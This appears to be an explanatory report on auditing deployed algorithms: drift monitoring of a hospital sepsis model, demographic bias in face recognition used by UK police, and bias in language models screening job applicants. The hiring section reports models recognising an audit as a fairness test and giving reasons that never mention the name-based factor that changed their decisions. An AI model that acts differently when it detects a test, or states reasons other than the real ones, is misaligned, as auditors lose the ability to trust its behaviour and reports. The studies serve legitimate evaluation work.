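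Once labels are available, staff can check calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk do fall ill. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) defines the calibration error at time *t* as

ECE(*t*) = E[ | P̂ₜ(*Y* = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *t*) | ],

the average gap between the predicted probability and the true one at that time. Nobody can observe a single patient's true probability, so analysts sort patients into bands by predicted risk and compare each band's average prediction with the share who fell ill. Suppose a new treatment halves everyone's risk. The model still ranks patients in the same order and its AUC barely moves, but only 10% of the patients in the 20% band now fall ill.

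Some tools estimate a model's accuracy without labels, using the model's confidence scores. They work only while the model remains calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* explains that they typically overestimate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

A hospital without labels can still watch the inputs or the scores. The population stability index (PSI) compares their current distribution with a baseline. Sort the patients into groups, and let *eᵢ* be the share in group *i* at baseline and *aᵢ* the share now. Then

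PSI = Σᵢ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*).

A group whose share has not changed adds zero. Any other group adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable.

| Risk group | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
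| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The high-risk group has grown from 200 to 300 of every 1,000 patients, so nurses who check each high-risk patient now have 50% more to see. The index is still well below the alarm threshold.

The pandemic figures would barely have set off the alarm either. With two groups, patients with an alert and patients without, the change over those six weeks gives an index of 0.102. A week earlier the index was 0.03, even though the share of patients with alerts had already risen from 9% to 15%. More groups could only have raised these numbers, but a two-group monitor would have gone off at about the time Michigan switched the alerts off.

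More sensitive tests have the opposite fault of flagging changes that make no practical difference. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

Input monitoring also misses pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this kind of shift experimentally. The model's accuracy collapsed, but the detector raised no more alarms than when nothing had changed. The new meaning of fever in 2020 was partly a change of this kind. People noticed it because the pandemic also changed which patients were in the hospital and how many alerts they set off.

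Checking a sample of outcomes can reveal such a change, but slowly. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Available Guardrails* on a system that sorts written requests by intent. They turned a small fraction of its confident, correct answers into errors and had a monitor label 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, the monitor detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. Small samples explain much of this, because a rise from five to seven or eight errors in a hundred checked answers could easily be chance. The monitor also checked the data 40 times, so it had to be stricter each time to avoid false alarms. The 11.3% figure will not carry over to hospitals, but the same statistical limits apply when a hospital reviews a sample of patient records.

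### Epic's reply and the second model

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement reported by Jercich, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. It said this threshold suited a team that wants to flag more possible cases, but attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes correspondence in which Epic also objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies.

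The argument about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the hospital used it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%. Changing the threshold could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

Epic had a better case on definitions and local calibration. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the original model that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. The same hospital study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after staff began receiving alerts. But it was a before-and-after comparison, and Dutta and colleagues warn that extra attention to sepsis may have brought in milder cases, which would make survival look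 better.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as identified by the consensus definition instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients' data. It still uses medication and procedure records, so retraining alone does not stop its predictions from reflecting doctors' decisions.

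Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems after each had adopted the locally tuned version. They compared the sites at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
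| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one outperformed it at every site. The timing problem had also shrunk, since accuracy hardly dropped when the researchers removed scores produced after a doctor's first order. They also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no sign that the model performed disproportionately badly for any group.

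The required scores support Epic's point about tuning. A Michigan doctor who used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the patients a threshold of 14 catches. But every site had retrained the model before using it, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new design rather than the local data.

On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour (last row of the table). This removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all septic patients there.

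Dutta and colleagues tested a version of Epic's sepsis model trained on data from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. Over 198,494 visits and admissions, the AUC was 0.89 under the consensus definition of sepsis and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions tested. About two-thirds of these visits and admissions were emergency visits by people who then went home, and who are comparatively easy to tell apart from the gravely ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

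At a threshold where the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, 11% of its alerts were correct. That was about the same share as at Michigan in 2021, although the model now caught a much larger share of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 evaluation, found that 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make each alert more accurate.

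The warnings in Massachusetts came a median of 3.4 hours before patients met the consensus definition, which may still be too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the definition applied. The model looks better when compared with what doctors did in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that its correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order. Neither team measured whether the new model's alerts saved lives.

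Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Michigan, where researchers had published both critical studies, used it for live alerts until adopting the second version in late 2024. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

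## Face recognition from academic audit to police use

Outside researchers found the first widely publicised fairness gap in commercial face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman.

Gender Shades built a test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. It graded each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and the set was roughly balanced by sex and between lighter and darker skin.

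| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%, so two of the products were not far from useless for darker-skinned women.

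The companies had published no results by group, but the public benchmarks of the time show how a developer could miss a gap this large. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the well-known benchmark IJB-A and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A. With IJB-A's mix of faces, Microsoft's error rates would have averaged about 2.2%, which would have hidden the higher error rate for darker-skinned women, as in the example in the first section.

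### What naming the companies changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%.

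Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit and checked their own products, but their products still had large gaps. This suggests that companies responded more to bad publicity about themselves than to news of a problem they probably shared. The evidence is thin, since it covers five companies and the three named in the first audit might have been improving anyway. Those three also knew which portraits the researchers would use, so some of their improvement may not extend to other pictures.

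Public pressure of this kind also requires a product that outsiders can test. Anyone could pay to send pictures to these services, but researchers can't do that with a police database. (New York City later made bias audits compulsory for some hiring software, which a later section covers.)

### Classifying, matching and searching

Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising them. The audit's error rates therefore can't be applied to police searches. A classifier puts a face into a category without identifying the person. One-to-one matching compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In a search, software compares one picture with a list of known faces and suggests possible matches. British police use facial recognition this way, according to *Police use of facial recognition*,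 a government guide.

Matching and searching both depend on a similarity score. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how close two lists are. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the operator sets. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. If the network was trained on few faces from one group, it may be worse at telling members of that group apart and so give higher scores to pairs of strangers within it. Suppose strangers' scores average 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both.

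| Threshold | False matches in group A | False matches in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 32,000 comparisons | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |

A modest difference in average scores between two groups becomes a large difference in false matches, because only the highest scores count as matches. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio of their false match rates but produces far more false matches in both groups.

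Searches have a further difficulty, which is that every extra face on the list is another chance of a mistake. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability *f*, and comparisons are independent, a search of *N* faces gives at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Computer Weekly reported a 2023 test of the Japanese company NEC's software, which two British police forces used. At the recommended threshold, the false positive rate was one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Both rates equal one error per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, with a list of 19 million faces, the software would return a false match in about 27% of searches for someone who wasn't on the list.

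The fairness of that software also depended on the threshold. According to ID Tech Wire, the difference between groups was not statistically significant at 0.6, but at 0.58 and below the software was significantly more likely to produce false matches for Black people.

### NIST's tests

NIST published a much larger study in December 2019, covering 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. In many algorithms, false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have higher rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data was part of the cause.

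The best algorithms had much smaller differences between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* identifies six suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives, and notes that more accurate algorithms generally had smaller gaps. The association represents companies that sell security technology, but it acknowledges that most of the algorithms had higher false positive rates for some groups.

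NIST still tests new algorithms, and its results show improvement over time. The German supplier Cognitec clearly improved its accuracy between 2018 and 2024 for the group with its highest error rate, West African women aged 65 and over, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

Even top-performing systems still have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the top-performing system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio between the two extremes doesn't show how common the errors are, though. If the lower rate were one in ten million,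 the higher would be about one in 28,000. That rate would hardly matter to someone unlocking a phone, but it would produce many false matches in a search of millions of faces.

### Shops and police stations

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the trade regulator, alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had loaded it with poor-quality pictures. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused some of the customers. According to the regulator, false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security.

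British police use face recognition to search a national database of about 19 million pictures of people detained at police stations. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, forces make about 25,000 searches a month with images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells. Software from Cognitec returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator examines the list and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence before acting.

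The Home Office commissioned a test of this software and published the results in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory, the British measurement institute, ran the test and described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It took photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody pictures, which were divided equally between six groups by ethnicity and sex. The volunteer's picture was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914, where any match was therefore a false positive.

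With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is not in the database. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found, all groups** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive rate, all groups** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
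| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was roughly 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times the rate for white women, but seven in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true match rates now differed by race, at 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

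The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate at 0.80 could be from about 5% to 15%. The rates in police use will also differ from those in the table, because the national database is about 100 times larger, which allows many more false matches, and CCTV images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, white men accounted for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the national database has a similar mix, a search for a white man has far more chances of a false match than in the balanced test, and the ratio between the groups' rates could be smaller.

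A false match harms someone whose picture is in the database, not the unknown person in the CCTV image. The laboratory therefore estimated the demographic mix of the people who would be wrongly ranked as the top match, assuming that the people police search for have the same mix as those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of these false matches, compared with 7% of arrests, and Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests.

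The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for could affect the balance more than the software's bias did. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people South Wales officers selected for face checks in the street, but about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

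### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It would not say which threshold the police use, but it reported in its summary that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory found a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests the police use a threshold in that range. False positive rates at those thresholds differ widely between groups.

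Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on internal police documents, revealed that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. They received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the month after issuing it, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

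The Home Office upgraded the face recognition software in 2021. When it tested the software the next year, it found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

The police argued that the higher threshold had turned "a once effective tactic" into one of limited benefit. They also said that people check each result. The software makes no decisions, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time.

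In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven true matches in every hundred. In police use, it cut the number of searches that returned a possible match by three-quarters. Most of the lost matches may have been to the wrong person. But real images may be so poor that true matches also get low scores, and the laboratory warned that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality. Forces could have found out whether the lost leads were real by investigating a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

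The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only the week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### The checks and the replacement

The police responded to the test by reissuing their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. The laboratory had tested only the software, so the inspection provided evidence on the human checks that the police were relying on. Bot Mutiny summarises the inspectors' November 2026 report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. In a few cases, officers had relied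 too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

Police forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That figure does not show how many matches were correct. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the system, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none. The task is hard even for a careful operator, because the software picks out the most similar faces from 19 million. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, said the police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its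 "exciting possibilities".

Other checks had some effect in 2026. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after finding possible accuracy and bias problems. The regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

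In November the government promised a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. A replacement for the database software would also be available to forces from 2027, according to the announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026). A year earlier the Home Office had expected the replacement to be operating during 2026. Biometric Update reported that Cognitec already had a newer version of its software in 2025.

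The Home Office now describes the replacement, made by the French company Idemia, as "without bias". Its summary of the test results supports a narrower claim, that the software has settings with high accuracy and no statistically significant differences between groups. A real difference can fail to reach significance if the test is too small to detect it. The laboratory found no significant difference in Cognitec's false positives at 0.85 either, although the measured rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

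The police can also change the new software's settings nationally as operational policy. Cognitec's software already had a setting that produced no false positives in the laboratory's test, and in 2024 the forces abandoned a stricter threshold because it gave them too few leads.

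## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer who screens applicants with a language model can try a simpler fairness fix than a police force that adjusts a threshold. The employer can write in the prompt that race and sex must not influence the decision. This instruction worked well in early tests but failed when researchers made the tests more like real hiring.

More than 80% of American employers used AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In an early case, Amazon had dropped an experimental tool for screening CVs by 2018 after internal audits found gender bias in its recommendations, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) recount in *Who Gets the Callback?*. Amazon could examine the tool's inner workings because it had built the tool, but employers who buy screening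 software or write a prompt for someone else's model usually can't inspect the system that way.

### A fix that worked on bare prompts

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The method works even better on language models, because a model can evaluate the same CV twice without the first evaluation affecting the second.

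Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real CVs from people in information technology. They gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs.

Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring. Two warned against favouring disadvantaged groups as well as against harming them. With these instructions and little other context, the differences were about two percentage points or less, which agreed with earlier studies.

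### What realistic details changed

Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

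Asking those commercial models to write brief reasoning before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and individual instructions produced gaps of up to 15 points.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. The researchers deleted passages praising varied backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

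The bare test may have been too easy. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in it, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change the outcome. With the realistic details, they accepted between 40% and 83%. This can't be the whole explanation, since even the models that still accepted about four in five candidates developed a gap.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One CV described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. The model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of recent experience at technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to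 a recruiter who saw only that one.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and sex from the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran each model on artificial prompts that differed in race or sex, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then rescaled the difference to length 1, which gave a direction **u** that roughly tracks the trait.

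The projection ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ measures how far an activation **v** lies along that direction. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, the edit replaces **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*) **u**.

If the projections average 3 for one group and 1 for the other, *b* is 2, and every candidate gets a projection of 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex, at every layer of the model and every position in the text.

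In the four open models tested, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit had a larger side effect on Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of bias, but the rise seems too large for that. Even if the edit had closed 12-point gaps on both race and sex by raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only about 12 points. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was, so an employer would need to check which applicants it now accepted.

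This method also requires access to the model's activations, so employers can't use it with most commercial models unless the supplier applies the edit. The "realistic" test still didn't closely match real hiring, since it covered one occupation and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

### Results that agree and results that don't

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same CVs, this time with job descriptions. They found smaller gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. In many other cases the models mentioned race or sex in their reasoning, sometimes only to dismiss it, so the omission that Karvonen and Marks observed is not universal.

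In a larger study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models for a yes or no on newly constructed candidates, using 6,007 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Every later model showed either no clear racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of them favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

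Other studies found that models favoured men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or an equally qualified "Ms. X". The share of recommendations that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across the models. Most models favoured the man, especially for better-paid jobs.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Every model gave higher estimates to the male versions of the CVs, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Much of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models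 playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

These results can all be true because choosing between two people, approving one person and setting a salary are different tasks. Bias can also depend on the format of a single task. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtle social and cultural cues. Bias was larger when the models scored candidates for a shortlist than when they compared them directly. Asking the models for reasons tended to increase bias, whereas reasoning had removed it in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings.

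*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no reliable effect of names in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. But the minimal prompts didn't describe the company or tell the models to be highly selective, so this result doesn't rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with fuller prompts.

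The study also shows how evaluation awareness can spoil an audit. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised comparisons, in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

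A model can also treat individuals inconsistently without favouring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries. Changing the name hardly affected the facts in a summary, but it sometimes changed the sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job, and those changes altered a model's later hiring judgements. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so comparing group averages would not reveal them.

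### The impact ratio

American regulators and auditors usually compare groups by their selection rates. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer interviews 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would have to look into the cause. The rule is a rough screen, because with ten applicants in each group, the same rates would mean three interviews against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

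The ratio can give a different impression from a gap in percentage points. The table applies the ratio to a well-known 2004 field experiment and to Mistral Small. The figures for the experiment are those that Gao and colleagues report, while the Mistral rates are estimates based on the model's average acceptance rate and racial gap.

| | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
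| Worked example | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.75 |
| Human employers, white and Black names | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small, bare prompt | 88% | 86% | 2 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Small, with Meta's details | 45% | 34% | 11 | 0.76 |

Mistral Small would pass the four-fifths rule in the bare test and fail it in the realistic one, with white candidates as the disadvantaged group. The human employers had a much smaller gap in percentage points but a lower ratio, because they called back so few people.

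An impact ratio calculated from real applicants does not show why the groups' rates differ. The groups may differ in experience, which matched CVs hold constant.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is meant to make these figures public. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not require ratios for age or disability.

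DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

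The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. If an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

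A posted audit may also reveal little about the employer that posted it. Under certain conditions, the city lets employers rely on an audit of historical data pooled from several users of the same tool. If ten employers of equal size use the tool and nine of them select men and women at the same rate, a disparity at the tenth could be hard to see in the pooled data.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
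|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers together | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| The tenth employer | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.60 |
| All ten, pooled | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,840 of 10,000 (38.4%) | 0.96 |

The tenth employer could post an audit showing 0.96 while its own ratio was 0.60.

A difference like this can arise even if the software scores everyone the same way. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. An employer that accepts 90% of men will accept about 84% of women, a ratio of 0.93. One that accepts only 10% of men will accept 5.7% of women, a ratio of 0.57. The threshold changed the ratio between groups' false positive rates in face recognition for the same reason.

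Employers can also give a language model different prompts, and Karvonen and Marks's results show that adding a company description may be enough to create a gap between groups of applicants. Historical data cannot cover a prompt that an employer wrote last week, or a new model that the supplier has introduced since the data was collected.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal test is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after a long series of job rejections. His case relies on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

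In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which applicants over 40 can choose to join. She reasoned that Workday's use of its recommendation system to score or screen applicants could count as a single policy affecting all of them, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

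The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley earlier in the lawsuit. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits can still rely on disparate impact.

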